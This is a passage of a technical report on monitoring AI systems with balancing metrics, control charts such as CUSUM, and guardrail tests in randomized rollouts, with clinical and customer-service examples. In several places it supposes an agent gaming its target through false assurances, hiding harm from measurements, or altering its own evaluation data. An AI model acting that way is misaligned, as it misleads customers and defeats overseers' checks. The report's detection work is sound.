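| Share of customers who return with the same problem | Closed conversations whose problem remains unsolved | Customer and order numbers; seven days | Leaves out customers who give up, and refunds can hold it down |
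| Time from first message to first human reply | Long waits for customers whom the agent cannot help | Message timestamps; same day | Leaves out customers who never reach a person |
| Refunds per 100 conversations | Money spent on ending conversations | Payment system; same day | Also rises when a product is faulty |
| Staff minutes per transferred conversation | Extra work in repairing the agent's mistakes | Staff software; same day | Rises anyway if the agent takes over the easy cases |
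| Payment disputes | Unsolved problems that customers take to their bank | Bank records; weeks | Too few to show a change quickly |

The return rate and the wait for a human are a sensible first pair because they cover one likely form of proxy gaming and one likely side effect, and both are based on plenty of events. If the agent can issue refunds, the company should track those too, since they are the easiest way to make the return rate look better than it should.

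The average wait for a human can fall because the agent stops transferring its most difficult customers, which removes the longest waits from the data. To detect this, the company can also count customers who ask for a human and don't get one.

Staff minutes per request are a poor balancing measure on their own. When the agent starts closing simple requests, staff are left with the complicated ones, so their average time rises even if the agent makes no mistakes. A team could compare similar problems before and after the change, but it would have fewer events to compare.

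### Baseline, authority and a pause

Once a team has chosen its measures, it should record them for some time before changing anything. An academic told Toma and colleagues that teams tend to discover an unexpected harm and then wish they had data from the beginning. A company may replace its support software at the same time as it introduces an AI agent, so it should save the old records and check that the new system counts returns and waits in the same way. How many weeks of baseline data it needs depends on the control chart it plans to draw.

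Somebody should also have the authority to stop the tuning and restore the previous version of the agent without permission from the people whose success depends on the target metric. It helps to agree in advance on what happens when a balancing measure worsens. Otherwise the team may add a penalty for returns and keep tuning, which makes the measure a constraint on the optimization instead of a warning.

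The steps above don't address unexpected consequences. To look for these, Toma and colleagues proposed an "improvement pause" after the change is in place, during which the team temporarily stops pursuing its goal. Their Delphi study supported using qualitative evidence alongside numbers, which suits a search for harms that nobody has defined yet. Neither study tested whether such pauses find harms that teams would otherwise miss, so the support for them comes from expert judgment and examples like the kidney injuries.

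The customer-service company could easily leave the agent unchanged for two weeks while staff read a random sample of closed conversations, telephone some of the customers, and ask the colleagues who handle transfers what has changed. The pause would also give the slower measures time to reflect a single version of the agent. If a fault affects one conversation in 50, a random sample of 100 has about an 87% chance of containing at least one case. For a fault that affects one in 1,000, the chance is only about 10%. Reading conversations is therefore a good way to find common harms that nobody listed, but the company would need another source, such as complaints, to find rare ones.

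### What regulators ask for

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release by actively collecting and analyzing data on their performance throughout their lifetime, so that providers can check whether the systems still meet the Act's requirements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 72*, as amended in July 2026). Those requirements include managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the monitoring covers some collateral harm, but the article doesn't specifically require a balancing measure. The European Commission has until September 2027 to issue guidance with a template for the monitoring plan. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the high-risk rules apply from December 2027 for one group of systems and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An agent that only handles retail orders and refunds would normally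 fall outside the high-risk category.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical AI as devices. Manufacturers must report adverse events, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that they can also submit a plan that describes future changes to a device and how they will assess those changes. Draft guidance quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* also recommends a plan for detecting changes in performance after release. The FDA (2026) had not settled how to monitor devices that use generative AI as of August 2026, when it asked for views on the question. Adverse event reports cover harm to patients, but they depend on somebody connecting an injury to the device. If an AI tool speeds up care for the patients it flags and everyone else waits longer, few people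 would think to file a report. Tracking the other patients' waiting times as a balancing measure would be a better way to detect the delay.

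## How a control chart turns a balancing measure into an alarm

Suppose the company tunes its customer-service agent, and the number of customers who return with the same problem rises from the usual 40 a week to 47. The new version may be worse, or the company may have had an unlucky week. A control chart plots a measure over time, with limits computed from the measure's past variation, and gives the company a rule for deciding when a number is unusual enough to investigate.

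### Common-cause and special-cause variation

Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart in 1924, and manufacturers used it first. It rests on distinguishing two kinds of variation. Common-cause variation is the ordinary scatter of a stable process. Even if the agent never changes, some weeks will bring 35 returns and others 46, because customers and their problems differ. Special-cause variation comes from a specific change, such as a new version of the agent or a strike at the delivery company.

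Mohammed explains in *Statistical Process Control* that common-cause and special-cause variation need different remedies. Reducing common-cause variation means changing the process itself. If 46 returns is within the normal range, asking the team to explain last week's figure wastes their time, and they may "fix" something that was working. Special-cause variation calls for a search for whatever changed. *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions*, a study of control charts in hospitals, argues that control limits keep managers from overreacting to ordinary variation. It also cites a randomized trial that linked the use of control charts to fewer adverse surgical outcomes.

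### A p-chart for returning customers

The right chart for a proportion, such as the share of customers who return, is a p-chart. Its center line is the baseline rate, and its control limits lie three standard deviations above and below that line. The standard deviation, or sigma, measures how far a number typically falls from its average. For a proportion p among n independent cases, it is √(p(1 − p)/n).

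With a baseline of 8% and 500 conversations a week, the standard deviation of the weekly rate is √(0.08 × 0.92 / 500), or about 1.2 percentage points. The limits are three standard deviations from the baseline, at 4.4% and 11.6%. A week with 22 to 58 returns falls inside them, so 47 is no reason for alarm, but 59 or more would be. A week with 21 or fewer is also worth checking, because the agent may have improved or the software may have stopped counting some returns.

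If the data follow a bell curve, about 99.7% of points from a stable process fall within three-sigma limits. According to *Understanding SPC Charts*, Shewhart used three sigma because it worked in practice. He did not rely on the 99.7% figure, because he found that most real data do not follow a bell curve.

How quickly the chart reveals a real problem depends on the size of the problem. If false assurances push the true return rate to 12%, each week's rate has about a 60% chance of crossing the upper limit, so the company will probably know within two weeks. If the true rate rises only to 10%, the weekly chance is about 11%, and detection takes about nine weeks on average. By then, about 90 additional customers will have come back with unsolved problems. There is also about a one in ten chance that detection takes more than 20 weeks.

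These figures assume that the company knows its baseline rate exactly. A baseline measured over only four weeks could easily be off by 0.6 percentage points. If the measured rate were 8.6%, the upper limit would be 12.4%, and a rise to 10% would take about 25 weeks to detect instead of nine. Twenty to thirty weeks of data reduce the typical error to about a quarter of a point. That is a long time to wait before tuning an agent, but the company may be able to count past returns from its records.

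### How often the chart gives a false alarm

The standard measure of a chart's performance is its average run length, the average number of points before an alarm. This number should be large while the process is stable, because any alarm then is false, and small after a real change.

A point from a stable process has a 0.27% chance of falling outside three-sigma limits, so false alarms occur on average once per 370 points (*Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*). A single chart with one point per week would therefore give a false alarm about every seven years. But a company that tracks five balancing measures for each of four customer groups has 20 charts, and if they vary independently, it will see a false alarm about every 18 weeks.

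A company can tolerate three false alarms a year, but if it adds more charts or updates them daily, staff may start to ignore the alarms. Wider limits would reduce false alarms but delay real ones, so the right width depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. An unnecessary review of 50 conversations takes an afternoon, which is a small harm compared with misleading customers for months.

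### Run rules

The three-sigma rule looks at each week separately. It therefore misses the pattern when returns are 45, 48, 44, 51, 47, 46, 49 and 45, all above the baseline of 40 and all well below 59. Run rules look for such patterns. The best-known set comes from a 1956 handbook by the Western Electric Company, and *Looking for Signals on SPC charts* lists its four rules. They raise an alarm for:

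- one point beyond a three-sigma limit
- two out of three successive points beyond a two-sigma limit
- four out of five successive points beyond a one-sigma limit
- eight successive points on the same side of the center line.

The eight weeks above would trigger the last rule. For a stable process, each point is about equally likely to fall on either side of the center line, so eight in a row on one side happens about once every 255 weeks.

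*Looking for Signals on SPC charts* recommends a different pair of rules, whose thresholds depend on the length of the chart. On a chart with 24 points, they signal if more than eight points in a row fall on one side of the center line, or if the line connecting the points crosses it fewer than eight times. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* reports a simulation of 2,000 such charts, half of them with a shift of two standard deviations midway through. The pair flagged 885 of the 1,000 charts with a shift and 73 of the 1,000 without.

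The three-sigma rule would do about as well on a shift that large, so run rules are mainly useful for smaller ones. If the true return rate rises from 8% to 9%, the three-sigma rule takes about 50 weeks on average to give an alarm, while the rule of eight takes about 30. But each added rule also adds false alarms. A chart that uses both rules gives a false alarm about every 150 weeks, compared with every 370 with the three-sigma rule alone. With 20 such charts, there is a false alarm about every seven or eight weeks.

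### The CUSUM chart

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart uses past weeks more efficiently, because it also takes account of how far each one was above the baseline. It keeps a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is how far week t was above the baseline, in standard deviations. Subtracting the allowance k every week keeps ordinary scatter from building up, and the total never goes below zero. The alarm goes off when Sₜ exceeds a threshold h. Teams often set h to 4 or 5 and k to half the shift they want to detect quickly, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. To detect a fall as well, the team keeps a second total for weeks below the baseline.

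In the customer-service example, one standard deviation is about six returns. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the company subtracts 43 from each week's returns (the baseline of 40 plus an allowance of 3), adds the result to the total, and investigates when the total exceeds 30. Suppose the agent gets worse in week 4, and the true rate rises to 10%:

| Week | Returns | Returns minus 43 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
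| 1 | 38 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | 44 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 41 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 52 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 46 | 3 | 12 |
| 6 | 55 | 12 | 24 |
| 7 | 48 | 5 | 29 |
| 8 | 51 | 8 | 37 |

The alarm goes off in week 8, although no week came near the p-chart's limit of 59. The total was last at zero in week 3, which suggests the trouble began in week 4, so the company can check what it changed that week.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives average run lengths for both methods, for data that follow a bell curve around a known baseline. The CUSUM chart uses k = 0.5 and h = 5. The second column of the table below converts each shift into weekly returns for the example.

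| Shift in standard deviations | Returns a week | Three-sigma rule: points to an alarm | CUSUM: points to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 40 | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 46 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 52 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 58 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast and gives fewer false alarms. It is slightly slower to detect a very large shift, because the total needs time to build up, so teams often run both charts. For the company's rise to 10%, CUSUM would take about five weeks on average, compared with nine for the p-chart.

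Starting the total at half the threshold instead of zero also makes CUSUM more sensitive just after a repair, when the company wants to know whether the repair worked. The average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation drops from 10.4 points to 6.4, while false alarms become only slightly more frequent, at one per 430 points instead of 465.

### Charts for rare events

With only about two payment disputes a week, a p-chart would have an upper limit of about six and a lower limit below zero. If disputes doubled to four a week, the chart would still take about nine weeks on average to give an alarm. The company could group the data by month, but then it would have to wait a month for each point.

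One alternative is to plot the gap between events, measured in cases on a G-chart or in time on a T-chart. *SPC Charts for Rare Events* illustrates them with 2,193 births, 16 of which involved asphyxia, a dangerous lack of oxygen. A run of at least 518 births without asphyxia would be evidence of improvement. But gaps between rare events vary so much that the lower limit is zero, and no gap can be short enough to cross it. The G-chart is therefore better at showing improvement than deterioration, which is a drawback for a balancing measure.

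A CUSUM chart for yes-or-no outcomes avoids this problem by updating the total after every case. To detect a doubling of the odds of a dispute from the company's baseline of 0.4%, the chart adds ln 2 − ln 1.004, or about 0.69, for each dispute and subtracts ln 1.004, or about 0.004, for every other conversation. At the baseline rate, the subtractions outweigh the additions and the total stays near zero. If disputes double, the total rises by about 0.8 a week and reaches the usual threshold of 3.5 in about a month. That threshold is a convention, so the company should simulate its own data to see how many false alarms the threshold would cause.

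Some harms, such as the agent sending one customer's address to another, may never have happened. If a harm has not occurred in n cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This is because the chance of seeing no events at a true rate of p is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After one week and 500 conversations without such an error, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or three customers a week. After ten such weeks, it could still be as high as one in 1,700.

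### Control charts for clinical AI

Hospitals already use control charts for their own work, and *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) proposes using them for algorithms too. It recommends that each hospital have a unit where clinicians, statisticians and IT staff work together to monitor and update its AI systems.

The running example is a hypothetical system that warns doctors when a patient's blood pressure is about to drop. Its predictions will never be perfect, and errors within the manufacturer's specification are common-cause variation. If the hospital adopts new guidelines for treating low blood pressure, a patient's medication history may no longer predict the same thing. The resulting errors are special-cause variation.

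Feng and colleagues simulated such a system with one new patient at each time step. At step 30 they slightly changed the patients' average starting blood pressure and made a larger change to how starting blood pressure and heart rate related to later blood pressure. They ran CUSUM charts on both inputs and on the prediction errors, and the alarm came at step 35. The simulation illustrates the method but is weak evidence about how well it works in a hospital. Feng and colleagues noted that very few studies had evaluated continuous monitoring on medical data.

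Charting the inputs as well as the errors helps find the cause. If the errors grow while the inputs stay the same, a change in patients is unlikely to be the reason. The customer-service company could similarly chart the mix of problems that customers bring. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 simulation study of AI for medical scans, accounts for the inputs within the CUSUM itself. Its method predicts how likely each scan is to get a positive finding from facts such as the patient's age and sex, then adds up the differences between the predictions and what the AI reports.

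Feng and colleagues also suggested charting a faster outcome as an early warning when the main outcome takes a long time to observe. If an algorithm predicts 30-day survival, for example, the hospital can chart how well it predicts five-day survival. Similarly, the company could count returns within two days while it waits for the seven-day figure.

### The FDA's CUSUM work

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024), FDA researchers Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues tested control charts on a simulated clinic that processes 100 CT images a day. In the first month, up to 1% of the images showed the body from the wrong angle for the AI system. In the second month, 3% to 5% did. A three-sigma chart of daily averages flagged only day 37, and the following days looked normal, so a reader might have dismissed the flag. A CUSUM chart gave an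 alarm two days after the change.

In *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues tested CUSUM on an AI system that looks for breast cancer in mammograms. They ran it on 100 cancer-free exams a day for 60 days, then for another 60 days on noise-filtered images, such as a clinic might produce after changing its software. They repeated this 1,000 times with different random sets of exams. The filter raised the system's specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears, from 83.7% to 87.6%. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, CUSUM detected the change in 3.1 days on average and gave a false alarm every 285 days. Raising h to 5 delayed detection by one day and increased the time between false alarms to 990 days.

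In this test, the alarm reported an improvement in specificity. A control chart detects change, and someone still has to work out whether the change is harmful. (Here, for example, the filter might also have made the system miss more cancers, which specificity does not measure.)

Specificity is also hard to use as a daily measure because the hospital must know which patients were healthy. In *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026) instead charted the share of exams that the AI called negative, which requires no diagnosis. When this share shifted by 1.5 standard deviations, CUSUM detected it within five days on average, with 293 days between false alarms. With about 40 exams a day, they expected almost no false alarms in 60 days. However, the share of negative results can change because different patients come in, and it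 can stay the same if the AI misses some cancers and wrongly flags an equal number of healthy patients.

The FDA has released a free tool, AIM-CU, that takes the user's acceptable false-alarm rate and calculates the CUSUM settings and how long the chart would take to detect a change of a given size. The tool carries a disclaimer that using it does not imply FDA endorsement or bring any advantage in regulatory decisions.

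Control charts have worked less well in other tests. *KAISEN* (2026) ran CUSUM on models that predict patients' risk of 16 diseases, with a shift introduced halfway through each of 48 runs. At the most sensitive threshold, CUSUM detected 41 of the shifts but gave 59 false alarms. Doubling the threshold cut the false alarms to 11 and the detections to 38. Because even the most sensitive threshold missed seven shifts, tuning the threshold could not catch them all.

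### What to do after an alarm

An alarm shows that a measure has probably changed, but it doesn't identify the cause. The company should check the data before attributing the change to the agent. *Looking for Signals on SPC charts* notes that isolated extreme points often come from data or sampling errors. For example, the software may have counted some customers twice, or a change in order numbers may have made unrelated conversations look like returns.

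If the data are sound, the team next looks for what changed. Feng and colleagues recommend a cause-and-effect diagram, which lists possible causes by category so that a team doesn't settle on the first plausible one. In the example, a faulty product might have caused more problems that take two conversations to solve, or the delivery company might have been late. If neither explains the rise, the team can compare how often customers came back before and after each new version of the agent, and read those customers' conversations.

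An automated scoring system can also cause an alarm. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) considers an AI judge that scores the work of another AI system, such as one that writes up doctors' notes. It proposes a CUSUM chart of how often clinicians disagree with the judge when they check a random sample. If disagreement rises, the judge, the system it scores or the mix of patients may have changed, so the paper recommends reviewing all three after an alarm, along with the scoring instructions.

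The company needs to know the cause before it can make a good decision about the change. Restoring the previous version helps if the agent is giving false assurances, but achieves nothing if a faulty product is to blame. Tuning should stop during the search, so that new versions don't make the cause harder to find. If the harm is serious, it may make sense to restore the old version immediately and investigate afterwards. Even this can go wrong if the part being switched off also prevents harm. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* gives the example of a judge that blocks unsafe outputs, and advises hospitals to test the fallback before release.

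### Why a quiet chart does not show that nothing was harmed

A control chart can run for a long time without raising an alarm. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a system that predicts the results of patients' blood cultures. From October 2021 to September 2022, no measure of the system's predictive accuracy crossed a control limit, although the patients included 328 cases of COVID-19, a disease absent from its training data. This is good evidence against a large loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show whether there were harms that don't affect accuracy, such as doctors relying too much on the predictions.

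A control chart can also fail to signal harm that does affect the measure. If the company's true return rate rises to 10%, the p-chart still has about a 35% chance of giving no alarm in the first nine weeks. If returns among Spanish-speaking customers double from four a week to eight while everyone else's stay the same, the overall rate rises only to 8.8%, and the p-chart would take about 80 weeks on average to give an alarm.

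Harm that already existed when the company recorded its baseline is included in the center line, so it never triggers an alarm. For example, some of the 40 customers who return in a normal week may do so because the agent has always misled them. The calculations also assume that the weeks are independent and that the baseline remains a fair comparison, but these assumptions are often false for AI systems.

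The company can at least calculate how much harm its data can't rule out. If the return rate averages exactly 8% over ten weeks, the true rate could still be about 8.8%, or four more unhappy customers a week. To claim that the new agent does no serious harm, the company has to decide how large a rise it would tolerate and rule out anything larger, preferably by comparing customers randomly assigned to the old and new versions.

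## Guardrail metrics in randomized rollouts

If a new version of the customer-service agent goes live in the same week as a delivery strike, a control chart can't separate their effects on the return rate. A randomized rollout avoids this problem by running the old and new versions at the same time and randomly assigning each customer to one of them. The strike raises the return rate in both groups, so the difference between the groups still reflects the effect of the new version.

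The customers who keep the old version form a control group, which replaces the baseline. The company no longer needs 20 to 30 weeks of earlier data or has to judge whether last spring is a fair comparison for this autumn.

However, a randomized rollout needs more data than a control chart. A control chart can use all 500 weekly conversations to measure the new version, while a rollout gives each version 250. Because both return rates are also uncertain, a rollout needs about four times as many conversations to measure a change as precisely as a chart with an exactly known baseline. The result also applies only to the conditions during the test, so findings from a quiet month may not hold at Christmas.

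### Spotify's decision rule

Spotify uses a rule, set out formally by Schultzberg and colleagues, to decide whether to release a change based on four types of metric. Success metrics are the ones the change targets. Guardrail metrics may worsen, but by less than the non-inferiority margin (a stated amount). Deterioration metrics, which include every success and guardrail metric plus extras such as the share of users whose app crashes, must not get detectably worse at all. Quality metrics check that the experiment itself worked.

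Each test starts from an assumption, called the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the data would be surprising were it true. In the table, m is the margin and δ is the true improvement in a metric, so a negative δ means harm.

| Metric | Null hypothesis | Alternative | Spotify ships only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | δ ≤ 0 | δ > 0 | at least one test rejects the null |
| Guardrail | δ ≤ −m | δ > −m | every test rejects the null |
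| Deterioration | δ ≥ 0 | δ < 0 | no test rejects the null |
| Quality | the experiment is sound | it is faulty | no test rejects the null |

A guardrail test starts from the assumption that a change does unacceptable harm, so the change does not pass until the data show otherwise. The same lack of data would trigger no alarm on a control chart, which starts from the assumption that nothing has changed and signals only when harm becomes visible.

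Suppose the company sets a margin of two percentage points for the return rate. In the first week, 20 of 250 customers return under the old version and 24 of 250 under the new one. Chance could easily produce this difference, so neither a control chart nor a deterioration test would signal a problem. But at 95% confidence the true rise could be as large as 5.8 points, so the new version fails the guardrail test. After nine weeks, with about 2,250 conversations per version, rates of 8.0% and 8.3% would rule out a rise of more than about 1.6 points, and the new version would pass.

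Many companies use a weaker standard for changes that users should not notice, such as moving to new servers. They approve the change if the confidence interval for its effect includes zero. *Neutral Is Not Free* (Alcain, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this rule is easiest to pass when data are scarce. With a lot of data, it blocks changes whose harm is trivial.

Halving the margin quadruples the data needed, so a team in a hurry may choose a wide one. This is one reason Spotify also runs deterioration tests on its guardrails. With 20,000 conversations per version and return rates of 8% and 9%, the new version would pass a guardrail test with a two-point margin, but the deterioration test would show that it is clearly worse.

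The quality tests catch failures that would make the other results meaningless. If the software should split 4,550 conversations evenly but records 2,400 for the old version and 2,150 for the new one, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The new version may be crashing and losing the records of its unhappiest customers.

### Why more guardrails require more data

If a change truly worsens one guardrail by the full margin, that guardrail's test has a 5% chance of passing it at the usual 5% significance level. Adding more guardrails can't raise this chance, because the change has to pass them all, so guardrails need no correction for false positives. Success metrics do need one, because a change has to succeed on only one of them, and each extra metric gives it another chance to succeed by luck. Spotify divides the 5% by the number of success metrics.

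Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, also argues that wrongly passing a guardrail does no harm if a success metric truly improved, because shipping was then the right decision. That seems wrong, since a real gain in closed conversations doesn't justify an unacceptable rise in returns. The conclusion still holds because each guardrail's own test already limits the chance of this error to 5%.

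Adding guardrails makes a harmless change less likely to pass them all. The power of a guardrail test is the probability that it passes a harmless change, so a test with 80% power fails one such change in five. With ten independent guardrails at 80% power each, a harmless change passes all ten only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 98% power each, it passes all ten 82% of the time.

Schultzberg and colleagues therefore divide the tolerated failure rate by the number of guardrails plus one, with the extra one covering the success metrics. With ten guardrails and 80% power overall, each test can fail a harmless change only 1.8% of the time. For the return rate with a two-point margin, going from 80% to 98% power raises the required sample from about 2,275 conversations per version to about 5,000 and lengthens the rollout from nine weeks to 20.

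In simulations with five success metrics and five guardrails, all independent, a change that truly improved the success metrics and harmed nothing shipped only 26% of the time under the rule without corrections, compared with 86% with them. If the guardrails rise and fall together, experiments that use the correction collect more data than necessary.

Stopping a test early is different because a false alarm on any one metric is enough to stop it, so the deterioration and quality tests do need a correction for false positives. Teams can run these tests repeatedly during the rollout, much as they would check a control chart, as long as the calculation accounts for the repeated testing.

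The data requirement gives teams a reason to leave guardrails out, and Schultzberg and colleagues report that experimenters hesitate to include metrics that need large samples. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* counts an experiment that finds no effect as informative only if it had enough power on every metric. Most of the experiments that fell short of this standard had enough data for several metrics but not all.

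It is hard to tell how often guardrails find real harm. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, first attributes the 42% to guardrails that detected regressions, but then says it includes changes that merely failed to improve their target. Spotify also sells its experimentation platform, so it has an interest in reporting a striking figure.

### Veto, weighted score or escalation

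Applied strictly, Spotify's rule blocks any change that fails even one guardrail, however large the gain elsewhere. The rule is simple, and it suits harms that no gain could justify, such as the agent sending one customer's address to another. It works less well for ordinary trade-offs, because a minor harm can block a useful change.

A weighted score lets gains on one metric offset losses on another. The company might value each conversation closed without staff at $4 and count each returning customer as a $10 cost. A version that closes 30 more conversations a week but has eight more customers return then scores +$40, and the company ships it. The score makes the trade-off explicit and applies it consistently. But Schultzberg and colleagues warn that a good combined metric takes long research and broad agreement within a company, and that experimenters can find its results hard to understand.

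A weighted score also becomes the new target metric, and optimizing it risks harming whatever it leaves out. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026), which describes AI agents that improve a search engine's ranking, credits a single combined accuracy score with letting the agents work without human approval at each step. This is convenient, but it gives people fewer chances to notice a harm the score doesn't cover.

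The company can instead send a worrying result to a person. Airbnb does this to stop one team's gain from hurting another team's metrics, according to InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021). Its system escalates an experiment if the estimated harm exceeds a threshold or if the test is too small to estimate the harm precisely enough. For especially sensitive metrics such as revenue, any statistically significant harm is enough. The system flagged about 25 experiments a month, and the company stopped about five of them. The others may have been acceptable trade-offs or false alarms, or the reviewers may have been too lenient.

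Alcain and colleagues, who work at Meta, combine blocking with escalation. They calculate the expected loss from a launch, which is the probability of harm multiplied by its average size if it occurs. If the estimated effect is d (negative for harm) and its standard error is s, then

expected loss = s·φ(d/s) − d·Φ(−d/s),

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. The formula assumes no prior knowledge of how large such effects usually are. In the first week of the rollout above, d is −1.6 points and s is 2.5, which gives an expected loss of 2.0 points. After nine weeks it is 0.5 points. If the company blocks launches above 1 point and reviews those above 0.3, it would block the new version in week one and send it to a reviewer in week nine.

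Thresholds of this kind reproduced all 17 past decisions by a Meta committee, which had launched 14 changes and blocked three. When Alcain and colleagues set the blocking threshold with each experiment left out in turn, it matched all 14 launches but only two of the three blocks. A threshold on the probability of harm alone did equally well. The sample is tiny, and the comparison measures agreement with the committee, whose decisions may have been wrong.

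One proposal for handling several guardrails at once is to judge a launch by its worst metric when the metrics are non-negotiable, such as server errors, and by a weighted sum otherwise. A company can combine vetoes for a few severe harms, a score for routine trade-offs and a reviewer for results in between.

### AI agents that run their own experiments

*AgentX* (2026) describes AI agents at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, that propose changes to the recommender, write the code, run randomized tests on users and judge the results. In three weeks the agents produced 374 ideas, of which 100 reached users and ten qualified for full launch.

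Each part of the business has its own guardrails and thresholds. The system combines several business objectives into one score of long-term value, so a small decline in a single metric doesn't automatically stop a change. It blocks changes that cause severe deterioration and sends those that cause moderate deterioration to human reviewers, who can approve them if the gain is large enough. Some metrics are only monitored.

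In one case, the agents promoted videos that people tend to share, save or replay. Users' watch time rose by 0.021%, too little to be statistically reliable, while the number of active devices fell by 0.023% and measures of content variety also fell. The agent that evaluates results flagged that the change might be promoting bait along with good videos. A second version counted sharing and saving only above a threshold and adjusted their weight for each user's activity level. Watch time then rose by 0.071%, and the user-experience guardrails remained stable.

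Here, weak signs of harm led to a diagnosis and a better design, which is how a balancing measure should work. But AgentX also records why each experiment failed, including guardrail failures, and uses these records to steer later proposals, so the same loop can turn a guardrail metric from a warning into a constraint.

At a 5% significance level, testing 100 changes with no effect would produce about five winners by chance. AgentX also requires a minimum effect size, which should remove some of these, but repeating the tests on the ten winners would be a better check.

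Human review is the main protection against both problems, but some systems have less of it. In *A/B Agent* (2026), experts step in only for system-level risks and don't judge whether a change is beneficial. If a change violates a guardrail, the agent itself looks for alternatives. It's possible that no one then checks whether an alternative avoids the harm or only keeps it out of the measurements.

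It is safer if the agents can't produce the figures themselves. The agent in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) chooses which analyses to run, but fixed code calculates every number it reports. This prevents invented results, but the agent could still choose an unsuitable analysis.

### Harms that come too late

A two-week rollout can't show a harm that takes two months to appear. Rydberg describes features that users try because they are new and abandon within weeks, so an early gain disappears. Some checks cover a much shorter period. Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues explain in *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production* that Airbnb limits its near-real-time results to the first 24 hours of an experiment. That is long enough to catch major faults, and slower, more complete analyses follow.

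Small harms can also accumulate across launches. In the nine-week rollout, a version that truly raises the return rate by half a percentage point would pass the guardrail test about 59% of the time. Ten such launches would raise the return rate from 8% to 13%, even though each increase was within the margin. Alcain and colleagues add that teams may keep submitting variants until one passes by luck.

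The company can guard against both by keeping a random tenth of its customers on the original version for half a year. That would probably be enough to reveal a total rise of two points. But those customers miss real improvements. The comparison also measures all the changes together, so if returns have gone up, the company still has to find out which version was responsible.

### When users affect one another

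A randomized comparison assumes that the new version doesn't affect the control group. Suppose the new version makes more mistakes that staff have to repair, and all customers share one queue for human help. Customers in the control group then wait longer too, so the guardrail shows almost no difference in waiting time between the groups. A control chart of all customers' waiting times would show the rise, so it is worth keeping one running during a rollout.

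Kim, Byun and Jang (2026), in *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference*, studied this problem in a simulation based on 3.1 million New York ride-hailing trips. A platform pays drivers extra to work in certain zones, which draws them away from neighboring ones. The platform wants to increase total trips, but its guardrail limits how many trips can be lost in the 46 zones where riders wait longest. The researchers simulated experiments that assigned the payments at random, then used the results to choose which zones should receive them.

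In the scenario where only these 46 zones lost trips to their neighbors, 16% of the plans chosen by a rule that relied on the best estimates alone broke the guardrail. Kim and colleagues' method subtracts from each estimate an allowance for chance and another for errors in estimating the spillovers. It adopts a plan only if the reduced estimate still passes, and otherwise keeps things as they are. Only 0.06% of its chosen plans broke the guardrail. But it chose no plan in about a quarter of runs, and it gained an average of 176 trips per half hour, compared with 307 for the simpler rule.

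The method also needs a correct account of who affects whom. It assumed that only payments in directly neighboring zones mattered. When the simulated effects instead followed riders' trips between zones, more than half of the plans it chose were unsafe.

A simpler remedy is to change what gets randomized. A platform can assign whole regions to one version, or switch everyone between versions from one period to the next. The customer-service company could alternate its two versions by week, so that only one handles the queue at a time. But it would then compare a few dozen weeks instead of thousands of customers, and a backlog from one week could carry over into the next.

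It also helps to measure the shared resource directly. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this at Meta, where many systems depend on the same services. Engineers test new code on recorded requests, and one faulty change sent malformed data to a shared service and disabled some of its machines. Monitors now check the shared services and cancel an experiment after several bad readings in a row. Over three months, they cancelled about 5% of the experiments on one ranking service. Because polling takes time, the monitors can't prevent immediate damage.

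### Harms that no metric covers

Random assignment can't reveal a harm that nobody measures, and users can like a change that is bad for them, as they did in OpenAI's test of a GPT-4o update. A partial remedy is to have people outside the team whose change is being tested choose the metrics. Microsoft recommends calculating a core set of metrics, including guardrails, for every experiment on a product. According to Rydberg, Spotify requires both company-wide and feature-specific guardrails. Rydberg also recommends guardrails for particular groups of users.

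A standard set of guardrail metrics is unlikely to reveal false assurances from a customer-service agent, so the company still needs measures chosen for its own target. To help find them during the rollout, staff can read 100 random conversations from each version, without knowing which version produced them, and note anything that seems wrong. If a fault appears in eight conversations from the new version and one from the old, its rate is a candidate for the next guardrail metric.

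## Where control charts fail on AI systems

Feng and colleagues point out that many control charts come from manufacturing, where data are much more uniform than in a hospital and engineers have more control over data collection. Charts can work well on an AI system when conditions are similarly orderly, as in the clinic that Zamzmi and colleagues simulated.

Control charts suit the customer-service agent less well because the company keeps changing it, a fault may affect only a few customers, and every copy of the agent makes the same mistakes. The chart also depends on the company seeing every outcome and on the agent not altering the data used to judge it, and neither is certain.

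The calculations below are this report's own, except where a source is named. Unless stated otherwise, they use the company's 500 conversations a week, its 8% return rate and a p-chart with three-sigma limits at 4.4% and 11.6%.

### A baseline that keeps moving

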